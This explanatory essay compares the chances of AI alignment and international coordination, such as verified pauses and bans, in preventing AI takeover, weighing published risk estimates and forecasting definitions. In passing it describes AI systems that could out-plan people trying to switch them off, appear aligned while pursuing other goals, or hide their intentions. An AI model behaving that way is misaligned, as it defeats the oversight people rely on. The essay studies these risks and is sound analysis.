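# What a fair comparison of the chances of AI alignment and international coordination requires

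## What are the two routes, and why compare their chances?

AI alignment and international coordination are two ways of avoiding a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. On the alignment route, developers build powerful AI systems that reliably pursue what developers and users intend. On the coordination route, states or companies agree to slow, limit or stop the development of dangerous AI. People who worry about such a catastrophe disagree over which route is more likely to work, and their answers affect where they put money, careers and political effort.

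The catastrophe at issue is takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most accounts of how it could happen involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, since such a system might out-plan anyone who tried to switch it off. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants doesn't protect against a user who wants to attack. Takeover is the danger that concerns supporters of both routes.

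In one version of a successful alignment route, a company trains a system that is better at AI research than its own staff. Its engineers can inspect the system's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is pursuing the goal they gave it or only appearing to, and they hold it back until they are satisfied. The company publishes the method and its rivals adopt it. Amodei calls this kind of spread a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy published safety techniques and job candidates who prefer careful companies push the others to match them. Whether rivals copy a technique depends a good deal on its safety tax, which is the extra money or time a developer must spend, or the performance it must give up, to make an AI system safe. Rivals could easily adopt a method that adds two percent to the cost of training, but a company that adopted one that doubles the training time would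 fall behind competitors that skipped it.

The proposal *Coordinated Pausing* describes the coordination route at the level of companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They resume only after analysing the dangerous capability and putting precautions in place. An agreement that included rival states would need more. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic wanted the option of a slowdown partly to let alignment research catch up, so a person can favour coordination and still expect alignment to solve the problem in the end.

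### The decisions that turn on the comparison

A foundation with a fixed budget can pay for research on inspecting AI systems, or for research on how states could check one another's compliance with a limit. A graduate student with the right training faces much the same choice of career. Governments have to decide how much diplomatic effort to put into a deal with a rival, and how much safety research to fund or require at home.

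In a statement quoted by the writer Robin Sloan in *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He added that international coordination needed to become a top priority for governments. The second claim follows from the first only if we also assume that effort on coordination would achieve something.

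That premise concerns the marginal gain, which is the amount by which some extra effort would raise a route's probability of success. It is easy to confuse with the total chance, which is the probability that the route succeeds given everything people are going to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alignment route has a 40% chance of preventing takeover and another $100 million would raise it to 40.5%, while the coordination route has a 5% chance and the same sum would raise it to 7%. Alignment is then eight times as likely to succeed, but the money would raise the probability of success four times as much if spent on coordination. The foundation should care mostly about the marginal gains. A government deciding whether to let companies build superintelligence at all should care about the total chances, because it needs to know how likely the safeguards are to hold.

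The two quantities are connected. Amodei argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and societies change the risk. If he is right, any estimate of a total chance includes a forecast of how hard people will try.

### Grace's complaint about standards of ambition

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, objects to how people around her weighed the two routes. She describes people who spend fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence, find it very hard, and then dismiss the alternative of not building one because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She mainly argues that nobody should apply "such different standards of ambition to these different classes of intervention". People respond to enormous difficulties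 in technical alignment with enormous efforts, but they tend to treat the first serious difficulty in coordination as a reason to stop thinking about it. Grace argues that the field of AI safety would not exist if early safety researchers had treated the technical problem that way.

Grace's first guess was that people should "probably" attempt a slowdown, but Grace professed no strong view and did not claim that one would work. Much of the essay argues that slowing dangerous AI is more ordinary than it sounds. Grace's definition includes a general fall in funding, a shift of researchers from riskier to safer projects, and a halt to one category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Societies have held back valuable technologies before, and Grace's examples include human cloning, nuclear energy, and vaccines against strep A. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines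 from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. Even a delay of a couple of years might be worthwhile, since research continues, and politics and public opinion can change in that time.

Grace also questions whether AI development is a race, and imagines two sides that can each build powerful AI or hold back. A side that builds loses one unit. If only one side builds and the world survives, the builder takes ten units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses ten. The first side's expected payoffs are as follows.

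| | Second side holds back | Second side builds |
|---|---|---|
| First side holds back | 0 | −10 |
| First side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other. If the second side holds back, the first prefers 0 to −1 and holds back too. If the second side builds, the first prefers −6 to −10 and builds. With these payoffs, the game changes with the probability of disaster. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, which is the classic arms race, and above 90% it is never the better choice. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, but in the real case too, the difficulty of coordination depends on how dangerous the parties believe AI to be.

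Critics of the essay can reasonably reply that the two tasks differ in kind, so people may be right to be more hopeful about one of them. A research group can invent an alignment technique without asking anyone's permission, but an agreement to stop can fail because one capable developer stays out, and developers disagree about the risk. Grace gives eating sand as an example of something the whole world avoids without any treaty, but AI is more tempting. The next system is usually a little better than the last, profitable and harmless, and nobody knows which one will be harmful. Grace also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that pressure to slow down would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the lead to reckless ones. Grace counts nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive case of coordination, but nine states have nuclear weapons, and a similar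 number of exceptions might be fatal with superintelligence.

This reply is a better reason to give coordination a lower estimate than to skip the estimate. The two routes also differ less than the contrast between one inventive team and a whole world of signatories suggests. A technique that one lab invents does not prevent takeover by another lab's system unless the other lab uses it, or unless the first lab's AI can somehow stop the second's. Grace includes this condition in the technical task, which requires someone to design acceptably safe versions of very dangerous machines before anyone else builds the unsafe ones.

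### Is coordination so hard?

Grace returned to the assumption in a short post of 7 April 2026, *An easy coordination problem?* It names four people who run leading AI developers and say that AI poses a huge risk: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. If these four talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, Grace asks, would it really not happen? Could they not win over the other people they needed, and work out verification and policing? One of those people is the leader of China. Grace considers possible obstacles there (he won't talk to them, he is beyond reason or incentives, they have nothing he wants) and treats none of them as obvious.

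Anthropic gave the most substantial answer two months later, though not as a reply to Grace. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote in the post that Quartz covered. The inputs to AI have many innocent uses, and anyone who carried on in secret while others paused could take the lead. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes a further point, that earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, and AI does not leave that much time. There is also a financial obstacle. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Investors might replace a chief executive who stopped.

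Grace's question is mostly about whether powerful people could agree, while Anthropic's points are mostly about whether anyone could tell if they had kept to the agreement. The events of 2026 bear more on the first issue. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, saying that no lab could realistically slow down alone, as Axios reported. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it took nine hours for the four biggest labs to endorse a slower pace. These events give Grace some support, because they show that agreement in principle was closer than commonly thought. They are much weaker evidence about the chances of a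 verified halt, which nobody has yet achieved.

In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In the same essay he asks for a slower pace. He recalls a three-step plan from an essay he wrote earlier in the autumn: companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In the November essay he also outlines legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. The joint pacing and the approach to China belong to the coordination route as defined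 above. Amodei therefore rejects one form of the route and campaigns for another, so a single probability for "coordination" would not distinguish between them.

His reasons also fit Grace's game. If someone thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, then in their version of the game building is the better choice even when the other side holds back, so they will expect others to cheat. Someone who thinks disaster is likely expects the parties to want to stop, and sees the remaining problem as one of assurance. So a dispute about whether states will cooperate can be largely a dispute about alignment.

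### Why two bare numbers cannot be ranked

Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance that researchers solve alignment, and another gives a 10% chance that governments sign a treaty limiting AI. Alignment is not necessarily three times as promising, because the forecasts are about different kinds of events. Governments sign a treaty on a particular day and can break it later. Solving alignment means reaching a state of knowledge, and there is no agreed test for when researchers have reached it. Even then, a developer who knows how to build a safe system may build an unsafe one. Neither event is the final outcome that matters, such as no AI takeover by a stated date.

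Getting from each number to that outcome requires a conditional probability, the chance that one thing happens given that another does. Suppose that if researchers solve alignment, there is a 20% chance that every dangerous developer applies the solution in time and no takeover follows. The chance of both is 30% × 20%, or 6%. Suppose also that if governments sign a treaty, there is a 90% chance that it holds and no takeover follows. That gives 10% × 90%, or 9%, which puts the treaty ahead. If the 20% were 50% instead, alignment would be ahead again at 15%. The two original figures are compatible with either ranking, and they don't show what an extra year of work on either route would add.

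A fair comparison has to meet these requirements:

- Both estimates use the same definition of success, stated as a final outcome with a horizon, the date up to which the outcome is judged.
- A single rule fixes how much a partial success counts, whether it is a two-year delay or a method that works only up to some level of AI capability.
- Each estimate states how much effort it assumes and from whom, and the assumptions match.
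- The estimates take account of how progress or failure on one route changes the chance of success on the other.
- The comparison includes the chance that both routes fail together.
- The estimators break both routes into steps in equal detail.
- The numbers come from people who know both subjects and who use a procedure that others can check.

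## What do the published estimates measure?

No published estimate appears to meet all of these requirements, but a few come close enough to be useful. AI safety researchers have estimated the risk of takeover under policies ranging from an international deal to an open race. Three philosophers have shown how the chance of a lasting ban would combine with the chance of successful alignment. One research institute has ranked the two kinds of work without giving numbers.

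### Takeover risk at five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much political will there is to deal with the danger. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In his framework, more political will means a longer lead time, which is the period that developers can spend on safety before they have to go ahead. He describes five plans:

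- Plan A: states cooperate closely, and researchers get about ten years of well-funded safety work while AI improves slowly.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years for focused safety work.
- Plan C: the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way.
- Plan D: the company as a whole does very little. A small team inside it has limited computing power, and tries to get useful research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover.
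- Plan E: hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to create political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A assumes that states have already cooperated, so the 7% is the risk that remains, for instance because ten years of research may not be enough. It does not include the chance that coordination fails. The 75% is not a fair estimate for the alignment route either, because Plan E leaves out nearly all the effort that the route would need.

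Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, rather than having everyone work towards Plan A. That advice depends on how likely each level of political will is, as well as on the risk at each level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 5% chance of coming about and Plan D a 50% chance. Research that lowers the risk under Plan D by two percentage points then lowers the total risk by one point. Research that helps only under Plan A would have to lower the risk there by 20 points to do as much, which is impossible because that risk is only 7%.

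Diplomacy can do better than that, because it could change which plan the world follows. Moving 1.5 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would also lower the total risk by about one point, since the risks under the two plans differ by 68 points. A funder choosing between diplomacy and research would need to know how hard it is to move those 1.5 points, which can't be learned from the risks under each plan.

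### A deal that gives alignment more time

In July 2026, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) set out a much more detailed Plan A. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit directed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario, and Greenblatt is one of its six authors. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

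In the scenario, the United States proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal could work between states that expect each other to cheat. The two states take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They also trace existing chips, of which the team expects them to find 98.5%, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. New training stops at first, while existing models keep running.

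Companies later resume research in full public view. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when their AIs are about as good as the best human experts, and set those AIs to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, each side might also build its new data centres in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could then destroy the other's data centres without starting a world war.

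The agreement is part of the coordination route, but it mostly serves the alignment route. If researchers haven't solved alignment by the planned date, the pause may continue indefinitely. Alexander thinks going too slowly is also dangerous, because such deals tend to fall apart. He points out that the Iran nuclear agreement barely lasted two years.

Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much the alignment estimate depends on the deal. In the interview, he said that people would probably solve alignment if they had enough time and carried out Plan A really well. His overall view was that they would not solve it in time. A survey that asked him only for "the probability that alignment succeeds" could get either answer.

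### How likely is the deal, and how safe?

80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, gives a range of 3–15% across five of the authors. The ranges don't necessarily conflict, because "something like it" includes more possible deals than Plan A alone, so it must be at least as likely. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. When Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, interviewed Kokotajlo in August, he had already changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

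The 3–15% comes from Eli Lifland's comparison of several plans. Lifland is another of the authors. The table below uses Hamamoto's account of the comparison. The first column of figures shows the range across the five authors, and the other two show Lifland's own median estimates, assuming the United States attempts the plan from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
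|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading lab spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Lifland says that he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His estimates depend heavily on the outcome being measured. He gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, because people can keep control of AI and still end up with a war or a dictator. He gives Plan B a slightly better chance than Plan C+ of avoiding takeover and the same chance of a great future.

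The plans also differ in research effort and time. Lifland assumes one million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and 200 under Plan D. The period between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over lasts about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D. So the gap between 72% and 25% is the combined effect of a deal, five extra years and 5,000 times as much research. Someone who doubts that a deal would lead to that much research should expect a smaller gap.

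Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. Lifland's figures imply a 28% chance of takeover. They may partly disagree, but their estimates also measure different things. A takeover that leaves most people alive might not count as a total catastrophe. Lifland's estimate is also conditional on the United States attempting the plan, so it includes failed attempts, while Kokotajlo's seems to be conditional on the plan actually happening.

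The same difference may explain an apparent rise in Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk. In October 2025 he put the risk at 7% under Plan A. By Hamamoto's account, *AI 2040*'s authors individually put the chance of avoiding takeover under their Plan A at 70 to 81%. If that range includes Greenblatt's estimate, his figure for the risk has risen from 7% to at least 19% in less than a year. He may have become more pessimistic, or he may have assumed in one estimate that cooperation would hold for ten years and in the other only that it would be attempted.

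The authors disagree much more about a race than about a deal. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D run from 10% for Kokotajlo to 55% for Greenblatt. If both of their estimates for Plan A fall within the 70 to 81% range, replacing a race with a deal would raise that chance by at least 60 points in Kokotajlo's view and by no more than 26 in Greenblatt's. Most of the disagreement is about how well developers could align AI in a hurry.

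### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity might survive. The three philosophers describe four layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
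- Oversight: some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity survives if any one layer works. To find the chance that they all fail, Cappelen and colleagues take the layers in order, and for each one estimate the chance that it works in those cases where the earlier layers have failed. Call these chances *t*, *b*, *a* and *o*, for technical plateau, ban, alignment and oversight. Then

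P(humanity is destroyed) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

They try this out on several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
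| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |

The alignment fan's calculation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the cultural plateau fan's is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.4788.

The philosophers chose the figures in these rows to show how differences over single layers build up when multiplied, not as forecasts. Their own conclusion is less precise. They reject the strong optimist's view and think the risk of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk at or below 5%.

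In the last two rows, the alignment fan's risk is less than half the cultural plateau fan's only because the alignment fan's figures are higher overall. This doesn't show that alignment is the better bet, because the risk is a product and the order of the figures doesn't change it. If the alignment fan swapped two figures and gave a ban 50% and alignment 20%, the answer would still be 21.6%.

The order of the layers affects how often each one saves humanity. The moderate optimist gives every layer the same 50%. A ban matters only in the half of cases where science sets no barrier, so it saves humanity in 25% of all cases. Alignment matters only if a ban has also failed, so it saves humanity in 12.5%. This makes bans look twice as promising as alignment, although the moderate optimist thinks them equally reliable. Grouping layers also changes the comparison. The alignment fan gives alignment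 50% and a ban 20%, but if alignment and oversight count as one technical route, that route's chance is 70%, because both fail in only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the cases that reach them.

The formula allows one route to affect the other. Cappelen and colleagues argue, for example, that safety technology which prevents a small disaster might also prevent the public shock that would have led to a ban. They don't include this effect in the imaginary people's figures, and those figures don't show whether the layers tend to fail for the same reasons.

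Cappelen and colleagues also consider a different outcome from takeover. They say humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. By their definition, humanity would still survive if AIs held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Greenblatt and Lifland would presumably count that as a takeover if nobody had wanted AIs to hold power.

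These estimates cover a few thousand years, which makes any route that requires continued care less likely to succeed. Suppose a system of oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one such failure is about 2% over 20 years and about 86% over 2,000 years. A ban would have to last just as long, so the ten-year slowdown in *AI 2040* would count as a failed ban, even if it gave researchers the time they needed to solve alignment.

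### A ranking without numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on technical alignment research but gave policy work higher priority in its 2024 strategy update. Its governance researchers now consider an eventual halt to frontier AI development the most credible path to avoiding human extinction. They want states to prepare for a halt by building the capacity to monitor AI development and enforce limits on it.

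This is the most direct comparison of the two routes by any of these groups, but it only ranks the routes. Someone who gave a halt a 2% chance and alignment 1% would rank them the same way as someone who gave them 60% and 5%. A list of priorities may also reflect how much additional work would improve each route's chances, rather than the total chances, for instance if other organisations already do plenty of alignment research. The later statement about the most credible path comes closer to a judgement of total chances, but it gives no number or date and doesn't specify how much effort alignment researchers would make in the meantime.

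### Which figures can be compared

The table sets out what each estimate refers to.

| Source | Event | Horizon | Condition assumed | Partial success | Are the routes linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AI takeover | No common date; lead times differ by plan | A given level of political will | Shorter delays are separate plans | Yes, political will buys time for safety work |
| Five authors' odds, in Hamamoto | A given plan happens | A US choice around 2029 | None | Weaker measures are separate plans | No |
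| Lifland's estimates, in Hamamoto | No takeover; a great future | No common date | The US attempts the plan from early 2029 | Weaker measures are separate plans | Yes, a slowdown allows more safety work |
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | Total catastrophe | No date | Plan A happens | Lesser harms don't count | Yes, the deal includes alignment work |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Humanity is destroyed | A few thousand years | For each layer, the earlier ones have failed | A temporary ban is a failure | The formula allows it, but the figures are illustrations |
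| MIRI | None, only an order of priority | None | None | No rule | No figure to link |

Two figures are comparable when the same person estimates the same event and only the plan changes. Greenblatt's 7% and 75% are comparable in this way, and so are Lifland's 72% and 25%. Both pairs show how much better the estimator expects things to go with more cooperation and more safety work. A single author's odds that Plan A or Plan D happens are also comparable with each other. These odds are forecasts of what governments and companies will do, so the higher odds for Plan D don't make a race more promising.

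Greenblatt's 7% and Lifland's 28% are both estimates of the chance of takeover under plans called Plan A, so they could be compared after checking what each plan includes. Other pairs have too little in common to compare. The 5–20% chance of a deal is a forecast of a political event, while the alignment fan's 50% is an imaginary person's opinion about the goals of AI systems. Kokotajlo's 15% and the cultural plateau fan's 47.88% are for different events, time horizons and conditions.

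None of these sources provides both a figure for alignment without coordination and a matching figure for coordination without alignment. The closest to the first is Lifland's 25% for Plan D, in which labs race and avoid takeover only if their modest safety work is enough. The closest option to the second is Plan S in *AI 2040*, an indefinite global halt, but Lifland's comparison has no outcome figures for it. *AI 2040* expresses sympathy for Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but also says it could plausibly collapse "within a decade or so".

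## What should count as success for both routes?

Supplying the missing pair of estimates would first require choosing an event that either route could bring about. It could be a step, such as governments signing a treaty or researchers publishing a method. It could also be a lasting condition, such as nobody building a dangerous system or every dangerous system being aligned, or a final outcome, such as humanity avoiding extinction, AI systems not taking over, or people keeping control of their future.

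### Steps and conditions

Steps are the easiest to check, since everyone would soon know if governments had signed a treaty. But a treaty could protect people well or hardly at all, depending partly on what it limited. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, wants a moratorium on superintelligence but doesn't yet know where it should draw the line. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists options including a ceiling on what AI can do, a limit on how fast it can improve each year, and limits on how much computing power companies devote to using AI for AI research.

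Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, expects better training to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Early events also reveal little about the final outcome. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.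 Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Forecasters might learn more from a treaty with working inspections, but they would still have to estimate what came after it.

Defining success as a condition comes closer to what matters, but each of the obvious conditions favours one route. If success means that nobody builds a dangerous system, the alignment route fails by definition, because it consists of building such systems safely. If success means that every dangerous system is aligned, a perfect ban succeeds automatically, because there are no dangerous systems to align.

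One condition that covers both routes is that nobody builds a dangerous misaligned system. But there is no agreed test for alignment, which a judge would need. The condition could also fail without a catastrophe if somebody built a misaligned system and other people contained it. Christiano said in 2023 that it was unclear whether a mixture of careful and careless developers would lead to takeover, since police forces and armies would have AI too. Nor would meeting the condition rule out a catastrophe, since a perfectly obedient system could help its owner seize power.

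A final outcome avoids these problems because its definition doesn't depend on how anyone reached it. But it can be hard to define precisely and take a long time to observe. The Forecasting Research Institute's team first wanted a broad definition that included an unrecoverable dystopia, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether one had occurred. They settled on extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. That definition is precise, but nobody alive today could verify that a collapse had lasted a million years. Ryan Greenblatt objected that it would cover only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from AI takeover, because AIs that took over might run a fast-growing economy and keep a good number of people alive.

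### How much the definition changes the number

In 2023 Christiano published a list of his probabilities, because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome" and he had several answers. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete. As forecasts, the figures are now of historical interest, but they still show how much one person's answer depends on which event he is asked about.

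| Outcome | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by later systems that AIs build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

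The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for other mass death, and 15% for other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia or unwise commitments. So Christiano could have answered 11%, 22% or 46% on the same day, depending on which outcome he was asked about. He warned readers not to take the figures too precisely, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. Even so, the rows differ because some of the outcomes include others, not because of noise.

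The choice of row also favours one route or the other. More than half of the 46% has nothing to do with takeover. Alignment research does little to prevent a war fought with new weapons, whereas a slowdown might give societies time to adapt. Coordination therefore has more ways to help if success means avoiding every kind of irreversible damage than if it means avoiding only takeover.

These distinctions easily get lost when people repeat the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces a list of individual estimates with a survey figure for extinction, then gives Christiano's estimate as 46%. His figure for most humans dying, which could happen without extinction, was 20%. The paper does add that people use "doom" for several different outcomes.

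A broader definition can also make a disagreement nearly disappear. In the 2023 study, the worried group's estimate was 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The longer period accounts for some of that change, because the sceptics expected much the same troubles, but later.

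Some evidence, however, suggests that small changes of wording matter little. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers reports that four versions of the question about extinction-like outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with three medians of 5% and one of 10%. But all four versions asked about something close to extinction, while Christiano's list runs from mass death to bad political choices.

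His statements in November 2026 were far more alarming. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development. He then told Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

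His 22% estimate of the chance of takeover had no calendar date and assumed realistic efforts to prevent one, while his later 50% estimate covers three years and assumes maximum speed, so the two aren't directly comparable. He may also have changed what he meant by takeover a little. In 2023 he defined it as a world governed by AI systems that humans had failed to give human values or much concern for helping people. In Toronto he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots", and that nobody could stop any more than one person could stop the US military. He didn't specify the systems' values in that description. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but we can't tell by how much from the figures alone.

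### The horizon

An estimate without a date can't be compared with one that has a date. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a guide to AI scenarios and forecasts, converts the risk of an event by a given date into a yearly risk. A 3% chance of extinction by 2100, for example, is about 1 in 2,500 per year for 75 years. This conversion isn't possible for AI researchers' median estimate of 10%, because their survey set no date.

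The horizon matters even more for a ban, which has to hold every year. If a ban has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years (0.95¹⁰) and about an 8% chance of lasting fifty (0.95⁵⁰).

The yearly chance of the ban ending may not stay at 5%. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that a long moratorium might come to seem normal and become easier to keep, or it might leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race. If the yearly chance fell to 1% after the first ten years, the ban would have a 40% chance of lasting fifty years. If it rose to 10%, the ban's chance of lasting that long would be about 1%. A ten-year forecast would give the ban the same 60% chance of lasting in every case.

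In a 2023 essay against indefinite pauses, Matthew Barnett gave a reason to expect the chance of breakdown to rise. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less of it. He wrote that even if a worldwide ban raised the cost of making computer hardware by 1,000%, ten years of progress might cancel the increase. More and more people would then be able to cheat.

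Measuring success over a short period makes the coordination route look better than it is, because a ban can delay the danger until after the period ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody builds dangerous AI as soon as no ban prevents it, and that without any ban there is a 40% chance that takeover follows immediately. The table shows the chance of avoiding takeover with and without a ban that has a 5% chance of breaking down each year.

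| Policy | Chance of takeover once somebody builds it | No takeover after 10 years | No takeover after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Ban, and nothing else changes | 40% | 84% | 63% |
| Ban, and researchers use the time well | 20% | 92% | 82% |
| Ban, followed by a sudden race | 50% | 80% | 54% |

After ten years, every ban looks much better than no ban. After fifty years, a ban that only delays the problem is just three points better than no ban, and a ban that ends in a sudden race is worse than no ban. Barnett worried about such a race because developers could use all the computing power accumulated during the pause to make a big jump in capabilities. The fifty-year figures therefore depend mostly on what happens when the ban ends, so anyone who estimates over a long horizon has to say what happens then. Someone may break the ban, its term may run out, or governments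 may lift it because they think the technology is ready. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause ends by default, while a moratorium ends only if society decides that it should.

Checking early also makes the alignment route look more successful, but probably by less. About a third of Christiano's 22% estimate of takeover risk came from later systems that AIs would build, after the first ones had behaved acceptably. He thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within ten years of powerful AI, so a horizon ten years after its arrival would cover most of it.

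Success on both routes needs to be judged at the same calendar date. Parts of Christiano's list instead counted time from when somebody builds powerful AI. That would work well for alignment, but if coordination produced a successful ban, the count would never start and the best possible result would have no score.

That date should be late enough for most forecasters to expect dangerous AI to exist by then if nobody stops it. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038, while Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. With a date of 2030, the two could give very different chances of takeover even if they agreed about alignment and diplomacy.

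### A ban that never ends

An indefinite ban could prevent takeover for as long as it lasted, but it could also deprive people of any benefits of advanced AI. Barnett thought such a ban quite likely, giving a 10–50% chance that governments would hold advanced AI back by more than ten years with no fixed expiry date. He argued that a temporary measure could become indefinite, as when Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. If companies had to prove that an AI system was safe before they could resume, they might be unable to for decades, because a system could be hiding its intentions.

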